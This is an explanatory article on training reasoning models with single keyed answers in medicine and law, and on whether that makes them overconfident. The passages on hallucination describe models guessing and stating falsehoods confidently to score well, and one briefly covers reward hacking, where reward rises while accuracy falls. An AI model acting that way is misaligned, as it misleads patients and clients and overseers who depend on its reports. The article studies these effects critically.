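# Training AI on single correct answers when medicine and law call for uncertainty

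## Keyed answers, and how doctors and lawyers handle uncertainty

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers commonly improve such models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to the same question, a program checks each one, and training then makes the accepted answers more likely. For many questions, the program compares the model's answer with the keyed answer, the one answer that a dataset marks as correct. The method first succeeded in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a result with a known solution or run code against tests. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, largely with questions from licensing exams. The bar exam is a similar source of questions for law.

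Doctors and lawyers often have to reply before anyone can know the answer, or when the answer depends on a fact nobody has mentioned. Both professions have working habits for handling this. Researchers disagree about whether rewarding only the keyed answer makes models overconfident, and about what to reward instead.

### A patient and an employment contract

A quiz for medical students at the University of Maryland describes an 18-year-old whose abdominal pain began around the navel 12 hours earlier and then moved to the lower right side. The patient is tender there and nauseous, with a temperature of 38 °C and a normal urine test. The keyed answer for the most likely diagnosis is appendicitis. A line above the options labels one selection "correct" and two or more "over-thinking".

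The keyed answer, appendicitis, is a good one, because pain that migrates this way is the classic course of the disease and the student is at a typical age for it. A doctor would very likely put appendicitis first too, but would also have to decide what to do next for someone who may have something else. The quiz doesn't mention whether the student could be pregnant, which bears on that decision.

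In a fictional teaching case by Haven and Roe (2025), published in *Educational Case*, a 23-year-old woman arrives with pain in the lower right abdomen, nausea, a temperature of 100.3 °F (37.9 °C) and tenderness at the spot that doctors associate with appendicitis. Her last period was nine weeks ago, and she has had light bleeding for two days. Haven and Roe begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually in order of likelihood. They put appendicitis, a ruptured ovarian cyst and ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) first, followed by miscarriage, a twisted ovary, an abscess and pelvic infection. The bleeding counts against appendicitis and a twisted ovary, but the woman has irregular cycles and it might only be a light period, so they keep both conditions on the list.

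Ectopic pregnancy is a can't-miss diagnosis, which means a doctor must consider it even when it is unlikely, because a rupture can cause fatal bleeding. A urine test is enough to make a doctor suspect one. In the teaching case, the pregnancy test is positive, ultrasound shows a mass beside the womb and no pregnancy inside it, and the woman has emergency surgery for a ruptured ectopic pregnancy. A practice question in the American Medical Association's *Kaplan USMLE Step 3 prep* describes another woman with pain in the same place but no fever. Its options include appendicitis, a ruptured ectopic pregnancy and a twisted ovary, and the keyed answer is the twisted ovary.

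Doctors also put off the decision on purpose. *Swedish national guidelines for diagnosis and management of acute appendicitis* (Salö, Tiselius and colleagues, 2025) tells clinicians always to use a scoring system that estimates the likelihood of appendicitis, and to reserve scans mainly for patients at intermediate risk. *Imaging in Acute Abdominal Emergencies* describes similar advice in an international guideline from 2020. Patients with a low score may go home or stay under observation without a scan. Patients in the middle get an ultrasound, then a CT or MRI scan if that is inconclusive. Patients with a high score, especially those under 40, may go straight to surgery, though the guideline grades even this recommendation as weak.

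Suppose an employee asks whether a non-compete agreement, a clause that forbids working for a competitor after leaving, is enforceable. The Multistate Bar Examination, the multiple-choice part of the US bar exam, gives four options per question and asks for the best one. Jacksonville University's library guide *MBE Resources* explains that candidates should apply generally accepted legal principles unless the question states otherwise. Under that convention, the keyed answer would be roughly that the agreement is enforceable if its limits are reasonable and the employer has a legitimate interest to protect, such as trade secrets.

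A lawyer would first ask which state the employee works in. The United States has no federal ban on non-competes, according to *Noncompete Agreements in 2026*, a July survey of state law (El-Aswad, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission issued a ban in 2024, but a court in Texas blocked it, and the agency dropped its appeal in September 2025. The law therefore varies by state, as these five examples show.

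| State | Position in 2026 | Facts that matter |
|---|---|---|
| California | Void | Narrow exceptions, such as the sale of a business |
| Florida | Enforceable for up to four years | A 2025 law presumes validity for workers who earn more than twice the annual county wage |
| Illinois | Void for workers who earn under $75,000 | The threshold rises to $80,000 on January 1, 2027 |
| Ohio | Enforceable if reasonable | Scope, geography, duration and the employer's interest |
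| Washington | Enforceable above an income threshold, for up to 18 months | A full ban takes effect on June 30, 2027, and applies retroactively |

An honest reply to the employee therefore states which result follows under which facts or which jurisdiction's law. Sometimes it is unclear which state's law will govern. California's statute (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600*) voids employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies, and *51 Imperfect Solutions to Noncompete Law*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, adds that the ban applies wherever the parties signed the contract. Florida's statute (Florida Senate, *Covered noncompete agreements*, 2025) makes a qualifying clause "fully enforceable according to its terms" and is written to override any conflicting law. It covers a Florida-based employer's contract if the contract expressly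 adopts Florida law. Someone who leaves such an employer and moves to California can fall under both statutes, and a careful lawyer would have to say that the result may depend on which state's court hears the dispute.

### Training on a key, step by step

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Distillation*, used an unusually simple form of RLVR to train a medical model, AlphaMed, from Meta's Llama 3.1. The only training signal was whether a multiple-choice answer matched the key.

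Suppose their training set contained the quiz about the college student, with appendicitis as option C. The model writes eight answers to the question, which differ because it picks each word partly at random. Each answer works through some reasoning and ends with a letter in a box. A short program reads the letter and assigns the single-key reward, which is 1 for C and 0 for anything else, including a missing or badly formatted letter.

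Reinforcement comes next. Liu and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that scores each answer relative to the others for the same question. It takes the answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

If six of the eight answers end in C, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the six then gets an advantage of +0.58, and each of the other two gets −1.73. The algorithm makes the word choices in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable, with a cap on how far a single update can go. If only two answers ended in C, each would get +1.73, so correct answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If all eight match the key, or none does, every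 reward equals the average and the question has no effect. Liu and colleagues ran 300 rounds of this training, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question.

The reward depends only on the boxed letter. If the keyed answer is C, a response that recommends a pregnancy test, names two alternatives and then boxes C earns 1, and so does a response that boxes C on a hunch. A response that recommends the test but doesn't choose a letter earns 0, the same as a wrong letter, so the reward favors guessing over declining to answer.

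Other developers vary the details. *InfiMed2* (2026), which covers a model for medical images and text, also uses eight answers per question, but weights accuracy nine times as heavily as correct formatting. *ClinicalGPT-R1* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses diagnoses from real clinical records, which have no answer letter to check, so a second language model judges whether the diagnosis matches. A correct answer earns 1, an incorrect one 0.1, and any answer without reasoning 0, even if it is correct. The scheme still accepts only one diagnosis per case.

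### Why exam questions became the training material

Exam questions are cheap and already have answer keys. Liu and colleagues used three public collections: MedQA, from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE); MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; and PubMedQA, whose training questions were generated by a program from research abstracts. The team needed no written reasoning from experts, no human ratings and no second model to judge the answers. The *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report* (2025) lists 27,000 medical exam questions checked by exact answer matching. QuarkMed's developers prefer such fixed rules because they give a stable signal and help prevent reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

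Liu and colleagues also mention that human preferences are difficult to collect in medicine, where clinicians often disagree about which response is better. This disagreement is one reason for turning to questions with a single keyed answer.

Exam writers remove the disagreement in advance. USMLE's *Step 2 CK Test Question Formats* tells candidates that other options may be partly correct but that only the "ONE BEST" counts. It also advises them to guess when unsure, because a blank counts as wrong. The Multistate Bar Examination likewise scores only the number of correct answers. These rules are sensible for comparing candidates, but the bar exam also has an essay part that is graded differently. The National Conference of Bar Examiners' *Instructions for taking MEE* (2017) says that an essay's value depends less on its conclusions than on the other elements the instructions ask for. Essays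 are much harder to check by program, though, and *Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) notes that medical reasoning models have been trained mainly on multiple-choice questions.

### Four situations that one key scores alike

Sometimes the profession has settled a matter and the model lacks the fact. One of the USMLE's sample questions concerns a young woman who apparently swallowed 20 to 30 acetaminophen tablets two hours earlier. Besides measuring the drug in her blood, the doctor should give N-acetylcysteine, the antidote. Rewarding the model for matching a single keyed answer suits this question, and more of that training should help.

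The college student's case is a different problem because information is missing, and medical knowledge alone can't reveal whether a person is pregnant. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) objects that work on verifiable rewards in medicine largely treats the response as a finished product, while many clinical decisions are reached through a series of requests for information. Choosing the right drug, for instance, may require first checking the patient's kidney function, allergies and other medicines. A lawyer faces the same problem when a client asks about a non-compete without naming a state.

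Some questions also have several acceptable answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues had a model write ranked lists of answers to MedQA questions, then compared the lists with labels from experts who had marked every answer they considered valid. In 43 of 1,149 cases (under 4 percent), the list lacked the keyed answer but contained another that the experts accepted. But the comparison required nearly identical wording, and under that rule the lists contained the keyed answer only 233 times. Counting the other accepted answers would therefore raise the number of matches by almost a fifth.

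Experts may also disagree about which answer is right. Surgeons traditionally believed that appendicitis always needed a prompt operation. Salö and colleagues distinguish complicated cases, which need treatment without delay, from uncomplicated ones, which often resolve by themselves, and they call the management of uncomplicated cases controversial. Some doctors advocate observation or antibiotics for these cases. The Swedish guideline does not recommend antibiotics for them, because in two randomized trials antibiotics did not do significantly better than placebo. A survey of Sweden's 60 surgical clinics drew 55 responses, which showed large differences in how hospitals handled suspected appendicitis. Doctors on each side of this dispute think the other side is mistaken, unlike doctors who accept two treatments as equally good. In law, theorists also disagree about whether such disputed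 questions have a right answer at all.

In all of these cases, the single-key reward is 1 for the keyed letter and 0 otherwise, although a useful reply would state the antidote, ask for the pregnancy test, list the acceptable answers or report the dispute, depending on the case. The boundaries between the cases can blur. The quiz asks only for the most likely diagnosis, and on that question the student's case is about as settled as the overdose.

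### Calibration and abstention

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that level of confidence. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes a model that reports 95 percent confidence but is right half the time. According to the article, this is more dangerous than a plain error because the user has no reason to seek a second opinion.

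The usual summary figure for calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. Researchers sort answers into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 90 percent confidence and 40 with 60 percent confidence. If 45 of the first group (75 percent) and 24 of the second (60 percent) match the key, the gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or nine percentage points.

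Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the information is insufficient. If the same model abstains on the 40 questions where its confidence is 60 percent, its wrong answers fall from 31 to 15. Its exam score also falls, from 69 to 45, because abstaining earns no points.

A low ECE can be misleading. A model that reports 69 percent confidence in every answer and gets 69 of 100 right has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. ECE also depends on the answer key. Suppose experts split 60 to 40 on each question in a set, and the key always records the majority view. A model that reports 60 percent confidence in that view describes expert opinion accurately, but it matches the key every time, so its ECE is 40 points.

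## The case that a single keyed answer trains overconfidence

The critics' case begins with what the single-key reward gives credit for. Part of the case follows directly from the definition of the reward, but the rest is a prediction about how a model behaves after training on it, which needs extra assumptions.

### Guessing beats abstaining

The best-known version of this argument is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares language models that hallucinate, or present plausible falsehoods as fact, to students who guess on an exam that, like the USMLE, counts a blank as wrong.

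They also prove that guessing is a better strategy than abstaining under any grader that gives each response either 1 or 0, accepts at least one response, and always gives 0 to "I don't know". The test-taker knows only how likely the grader is to accept each response. Because the number of possible responses is finite and at least one is accepted, some response has a chance above zero of scoring 1. However small that chance is, the response's expected score is higher than the 0 for abstaining.

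On a question with four options, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average and abstaining earns 0. A model therefore maximizes its expected score by giving its most likely answer, whether it is 26 or 99 percent sure of it.

The paper is mainly about the tests that developers use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its scoring instructions, an "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a "fair" reply with invented facts gets 5 or 6.

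Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in April 2026. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers counted and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, 21.8 percent to 20.2 percent. The original gap therefore came from GPT-5-mini's readiness to abstain, and a developer who chooses models by accuracy would favor those that abstain less.

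Damani, Puri and colleagues point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that RLVR brings the same scoring into training. Vempala also extends the argument to post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of text, in his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes the resulting models as "good test-takers" rather than "honest communicators".

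The proof identifies the best strategy under this scoring, but whether a model learns that strategy depends on the answers it samples in training. Suppose a model knows nothing about a four-option question, and seven of its eight sampled answers are blind guesses while the eighth abstains. The chance that at least one guess matches the key is 1 − 0.75⁷, or about 87 percent. When that happens, GRPO gives the abstention a negative advantage, which makes it less likely next time. Otherwise all eight answers earn 0, and the question has no effect. If the question were open-ended and each guess had a 1 percent chance of matching, the abstention would get a negative advantage only about 7 percent of the time. The pressure against abstaining should therefore be strongest on multiple-choice questions, which are the usual training material in medicine.

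### Why the likeliest answer crowds out the rest

Imagine a large set of patients whose records look like that of the woman in Haven and Roe's teaching case before her pregnancy test. Suppose that the keyed diagnosis is appendicitis for 50 percent of them, a ruptured ovarian cyst for 30 percent and ectopic pregnancy for 20 percent. The model can't tell these patients apart, so it names the three diagnoses with some fixed probabilities *a*, *b* and *c*. Its average reward is

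0.5*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c*

Naming the diagnoses in proportion to how often they occur earns 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 on average, while always naming appendicitis earns 0.50. The formula is linear, so each percentage point of probability moved from the cyst to appendicitis adds 0.002, however much has already moved. The reward is therefore highest when *a* is 1. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) proves the general result for a different reward, showing that the maximum of an objective linear in the model's probabilities can be reached by putting all the probability on one option. *SanSi* (2026) states that a 1-or-0 reward "trains the answer, not the probability" in a model that assigns probabilities to a set of options.

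Supervised training on the same labels instead shows the model the keyed diagnosis and raises the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average of this logarithm is 0.5 ln *a* + 0.3 ln *b* + 0.2 ln *c*. Adding a little probability to appendicitis raises the average at a rate of 0.5/*a*, which falls as *a* grows, while adding a little to ectopic pregnancy raises it at a rate of 0.2/*c*, which rises as *c* shrinks. The two rates are equal when the model's probabilities match the true proportions. Higher is better in both right-hand columns of this table.

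| Probability of naming appendicitis, cyst, ectopic pregnancy | Average single-key reward | Average log-probability of the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.38 | −1.03 |
| 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.45 | −1.25 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.495 | −2.31 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | −∞ |

The last row shows why supervised training keeps some probability on the rarer diagnoses. A model that gives ectopic pregnancy zero probability receives an unlimited penalty as soon as one patient has it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same contrast in general terms, between ordinary reinforcement learning, which maximizes the chance of a correct answer, and supervised training, which maximizes the logarithm of that chance.

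The collapse comes from giving a single answer a reward of 1 or 0, not from reinforcement learning itself. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) proves that, for models that sort inputs into categories, reinforcement learning with a logarithmic score as the reward has the same optimum as supervised training.

The derivation is exact for the average reward, but real training departs from it in two ways. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective by giving more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With the 50, 30 and 20 percent split, always naming appendicitis is still the best policy under that weighting, but if the three diagnoses were almost equally common, a mixture would do better. Developers can also add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which can keep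 some probability on the alternatives. Damani and colleagues left that penalty out, in line with other recent work on reasoning models.

Always naming appendicitis isn't a mistake if the task is to name one diagnosis. A doctor who had to pick one would do the same. But someone who asks the model eight times and gets appendicitis eight times will think the diagnosis is nearly certain, when it is right for half of such patients. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) describe a similar patient in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. A clinician might suspect appendicitis or a kidney stone and order a blood count and a urine test to find out. Puri and colleagues argue that training toward one answer can suppress such alternatives, and that recovering them afterward by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation.

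### Confidence and hedges that earn nothing

A model that always answers appendicitis can still convey the odds accurately by adding that it is only 50 percent sure. But the reward depends only on the boxed letter, so "appendicitis, 50 percent" and "appendicitis, 99 percent" get the same reward on every patient. It follows from this formula that standard training, as Damani told MIT, "gives the model no incentive to express uncertainty".

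Training on a single keyed answer doesn't necessarily remove a model's statement of confidence or make it less accurate. If the model states its confidence after the answer, that statement can't affect the reward. GRPO will reinforce whatever number accompanies a correct answer, but these updates cancel out on average because the same answer would have earned the same reward with any other number. The stated confidence can still drift by chance or as a side effect of changes elsewhere in the network, and the reward would neither correct the drift nor give it a direction.

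A doubt that the model writes down before it answers can change the answer. Training makes remarks like "but she might be pregnant" rarer if the model tends to box a different letter from the key after writing them, and more common if they tend to lead it to reread the case and find the keyed answer. Either could happen on exam questions, because their writers have chosen details that point to one option. The prediction that hedging disappears therefore depends on doubts leading the model away from the keyed answer more often than toward it.

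Accuracy also changes during training. A model that always reports 90 percent confidence becomes less overconfident if its accuracy rises from 40 to 60 percent, even though it has learned nothing about its own uncertainty. After this kind of training, a model tested by Damani and colleagues was better calibrated than before on the type of question it had practiced and worse calibrated on other types.

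Some of the overconfidence may exist before a model is rewarded for matching a keyed answer. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that models without this training already gave extreme probabilities to the word that states their decision. In one test, a model's prediction flipped to the opposite label, and the new label also received a probability very close to 1. The paper attributes this to the decision word only restating the conclusion of the reasoning before it. If so, the probability of the final answer is a poor measure of the model's uncertainty, both before and after training on a key.

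### When every training case has an answer

The questions themselves may also encourage overconfidence. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) gives an example from competition mathematics. Someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting with 1, and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. Shi and colleagues deleted the detail that the numbers start with 1, so the problem no longer has a unique solution. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

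Training only on solvable problems never rewards a model for noticing that a problem has no solution. Medical exam questions are solvable too, as the quiz about the college student showed. After training on thousands of them, a model might treat missing facts as unimportant. This is an unproven prediction about how models generalize.

Shi and colleagues kept the 1-or-0 reward but changed the questions. They replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones whose keyed answer was "I don't know", and three of the four models they tested then refused far more often on unanswerable questions. The proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't apply to this setup, because it assumes that an abstention always scores 0. Here, abstaining earns a higher expected reward whenever the chance that the key is "I don't know" exceeds the chance that the model's best answer matches the key. So this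 part of the critics' case is an objection to the set of questions, and it doesn't settle whether a single key could work with a better set.

The remedy suits missing information better than missing knowledge. A model that can't recall the antidote for acetaminophen still does best by guessing, because the question has a correct answer and "I don't know" gets no credit. The original theory also doesn't cover missing information. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, someone asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets a reply about cellphones. Their definition of an error doesn't account for this case, because the mistake depends on something that isn't in the question. The employee's question about the non-compete also leaves out a needed fact, the state, and the usual tests give no credit for asking about it.

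### Ambiguity collapse

In all of these arguments, there is a correct answer that the model doesn't know or can't work out from the question. Legal and medical questions can also depend on words with several legitimate meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model gives such a term one meaning, bypassing the process by which people would normally debate it. The definition covers words with several distinct senses, such as "harmful", and words with no sharp boundary, such as "tall". It excludes words whose meaning is clear from the context.

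Gur-Arieh and colleagues divide the losses into three levels, including process and output. In the process, a person who receives a finished answer has less reason to weigh the alternatives, and the power to settle a meaning moves from judges or legislators, who must justify themselves in public, to the companies that build models. In the output, the user doesn't see the other reasonable readings or doesn't learn that the case was borderline. One example, from research by Blank and Osofsky, is the US tax agency's online assistant, which asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on the result and only later learn that courts disagree. Another example is atypical patients whom a model forces into a diagnosis that doesn't fit.

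The third level is society, where one early reading can become the default. Courts face this danger too, because their decisions bind later courts. Judges manage it by deciding cases narrowly or by declining to rule until a dispute is ripe. A language model has no comparable procedure, and it may give the same reading to a great many people.

A model can be well calibrated about a contested term, such as "reasonable" in Ohio's rule on non-competes, and still omit the reasons judges disagree about it. It could correctly say that 70 percent of judges would uphold a given clause without saying what the other 30 percent would object to. An employee who wanted to negotiate the clause would need those objections more than the percentage.

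Gur-Arieh and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which several models applied Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios and disagreed in 85 percent of them about what benefits humanity. The experimenters treated this as inconsistency and proposed to reduce it, for instance by tightening the rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues regard much of it as reasonable moral disagreement, and think uniform answers could be worse because they would make a contested choice look settled. Training many models on the same key for contested questions would push them toward that kind of uniformity.

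Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and object only when the choice causes one of the losses they describe. They name training as one of several causes, along with how institutions deploy models and how people phrase requests. Their conceptual paper gathers examples from many fields but doesn't test whether training on keyed answers makes the collapse more common.

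## The case for keeping a single keyed answer

The woman in Haven and Roe's teaching case had the same condition from the moment she arrived. Her doctor had to consider seven possibilities because the evidence was incomplete, and further tests and surgery established which was correct. Many medical questions have a fact like this behind them, which a biopsy, scan or operation eventually reveals and an answer key can record.

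Before anyone knows the fact, the most likely diagnosis is still the best single guess. In the imagined population where half of the patients have appendicitis, that guess is appendicitis. Doctors need a best guess because they have to test or treat for something first.

A confirmed diagnosis can also help train a model to investigate a case. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. A language model starts with the patient's complaint, history and physical examination, then orders tests, receives the results given in the report, and updates a ranked differential diagnosis at every turn. The researchers used the confirmed diagnosis to filter the records of these simulations. They cut each record off after the last turn at which the leading diagnosis was at least as close to the confirmed one as the first guess had been, and discarded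 records in which the model only moved further away. Supervised training on the rest raised a small model's diagnostic accuracy from 51 to 74 percent on one interactive test and from 46 to 69 percent on a set of rare diseases.

Hsu and colleagues also give a reason to doubt ordinary keyed questions. They argue that existing medical training data present complete cases, which teach a model to reason but not to decide what to find out next. The models they examined often ordered tests unrelated to their own hypotheses, or kept an early diagnosis after the results contradicted it. Training on a single recorded fact can therefore still teach uncertainty if the case unfolds in stages, which exam questions usually don't do. The argument applies better to diagnosis than to treatment or law, because no test can settle a question such as whether a non-compete is reasonable.

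### Accuracy gains from a cheap signal

Training on keyed answers has produced large gains on medical tests. Liu and colleagues trained two AlphaMed models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on 19,178 exam questions from MedQA and MedMCQA. This table compares the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The other four tests were new to the models.

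| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 75.1 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 80.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 58.7 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 79.6 |
| GPQA, medical questions | 42.7 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 77.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 32.6 |

The gains on the four new tests suggest that the models learned more than patterns specific to two exams. The smaller AlphaMed also beat HuatuoGPT-o1, a model of the same size trained on reasoning written by GPT-4o and with a separate reward model. In a pilot run, training on just 1,200 questions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MedQA by 15.5 points.

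All six tests have fixed answer options, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may not capture real clinical reasoning. They also found that training only on the easiest questions, which the original model had answered correctly five times out of five, produced a model that beat HuatuoGPT-o1 on MedXpertQA. They take this as a warning that a high score may not reflect genuine reasoning. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee good calibration either. Among the models compared on medical questions in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration because it was overconfident.

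Some evidence also comes from real patient records. Lan and colleagues trained ClinicalGPT-R1 on 20,000 records and tested it on 3,500 cases from seven hospital departments. Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning on recorded diagnoses gave better results than supervised training alone.

Outside exams, trusted answers can be expensive, and *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points out that they become harder to obtain as models approach expert ability. QuarkMed's developers had medical experts review and correct the answers used for training. For 16,000 diagnosis cases, they also needed more than a matching rule, because a diagnosis can have synonyms and a record can be incomplete. According to the *QuarkMed Medical Foundation Model Technical Report*, adding a second model as a judge improved diagnosis by 3 percentage points over rules alone.

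Training without a keyed answer can be worse than training with one. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* describes training in which a model's own assessments replace the key. The reward keeps rising while true accuracy falls, and in the extreme case the model gives the same answer to every problem. An external key prevents this because the model can't change it.

A keyed answer is harder to game than a model's grading of its own answers, but a guess can still match it. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. *Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) reports that high-confidence incorrect reasoning accumulates during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

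### Confidence from repeated answers

Even if training on a key leaves a model's stated confidence unreliable, a hospital or law firm could estimate its confidence in other ways, such as by asking the same question many times. If nine of ten answers are appendicitis, the agreement is 90 percent. They could also calculate semantic entropy by grouping answers with the same meaning and measuring how widely the answers spread across the groups. It is zero when all the answers agree and, with four options, reaches its maximum of 2 bits when the options are equally common.

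Researchers often judge such signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Unlike ECE, AUROC doesn't measure whether all the scores are too high.

Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 medical exam questions, sampling ten answers per question. Semantic entropy gave an AUROC of 0.84 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.86 for another, s1.1-32B, compared with 0.66 and 0.74 for the average probability of the words in the answer. Both models were trained on written reasoning, so this result doesn't settle how well semantic entropy works after training on a key.

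*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that question. Two of its three models had undergone RLVR, which developers have applied mainly to mathematics. The table gives the average AUROC for all three.

| Subject | Stated confidence, one answer | Agreement, eight answers | Both signals, two answers | Both signals, eight answers |
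|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Health | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Law | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

The combined signal averages agreement and stated confidence. In health, using both signals with two answers was more informative than using either one alone with eight. The combined signal did poorly in law, where a wrong answer would outscore a correct one in nearly a third of comparisons, even with eight answers.

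Del and colleagues also found that agreement was much less informative when one of the models reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly, even with the same total amount of text. A model that reasons at length may reject alternatives before it answers, which would keep them out of its final answers.

Agreement across repeated runs is a poor measure of confidence when a model makes the same mistake every time. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, wrote 100 questions in which familiar cues point to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which suggests a brain bleed, but the patient has no brain. Five physicians averaged 66 percent, and the best four models, all from around the end of 2024, scored between 48 and 52 percent. Measured by agreement across 15 runs, the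 models appeared overconfident. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, the best model was consistently right on 45 percent and consistently wrong on 40 percent.

Training on a key could make this failure more common by narrowing a model's answers, as when it always names appendicitis for the imagined patients. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) found that a small model solved problems in fewer distinct ways after such training in 14 of 15 comparisons. In Python programming, the number of problems it solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to as few as 22. The paper counted different routes to a correct solution, so it is only indirect evidence about competing diagnoses.

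Developers may be able to limit how much this training narrows a model's answers. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that accuracy on new problems mostly levels off after the first few passes through the training data, while later updates keep narrowing the answers. This suggests stopping training earlier. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* reports that a modified training method called replay reversed the loss of variety without reducing correctness.

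### The probability of the answer letter

Repeated sampling is slow and takes a lot of compute. Reading the probability that the model assigned to the letter it chose takes less, and some developers make that probability available to users.

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, asked nine models 2,522 US licensing questions and had each model give a letter and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The typical rating was between 90 and 100 for every model, and the ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones poorly. The probability a model assigned to its letter distinguished them much better, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.70 for the rating in GPT-4o, and 0.84 against 0.58 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When Llama assigned its letter a probability of about 99 percent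 or more, 96 percent of its answers were correct, compared with 59 percent of the others.

Llama 3.1 70B is also the model that Liu and colleagues trained into the larger AlphaMed, so useful information about uncertainty was present before the keyed training began. But Bentegeac and colleagues had the models answer directly, and the probability of the answer letter is less informative when the letter only restates the conclusion of a long chain of reasoning.

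Even when a small model answers without reasoning, the probability it assigns to its answer can be misleading. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from a test of common sense. A model with half a billion parameters answered D with near-total certainty, but five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C. This disagreement triggered a handover to a larger model, which gave the correct answer, B.

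### Rescaling confidence after training

A third method corrects the model's probabilities after training, using questions with known answers. The simplest version is temperature scaling. A model gives each option a raw score and converts the scores to probabilities:

probability of an option = exp(score / T) / sum of exp(score / T) over all options

The temperature, T, is normally 1. If the scores for four options are 4, 2, 1 and 0, the top option then has a probability of 83 percent. Raising T to 2 lowers that probability to 58 percent but keeps the options in the same order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that the method therefore can't reduce accuracy. Platt scaling, a related method, adjusts the scores with both a multiplier and a shift.

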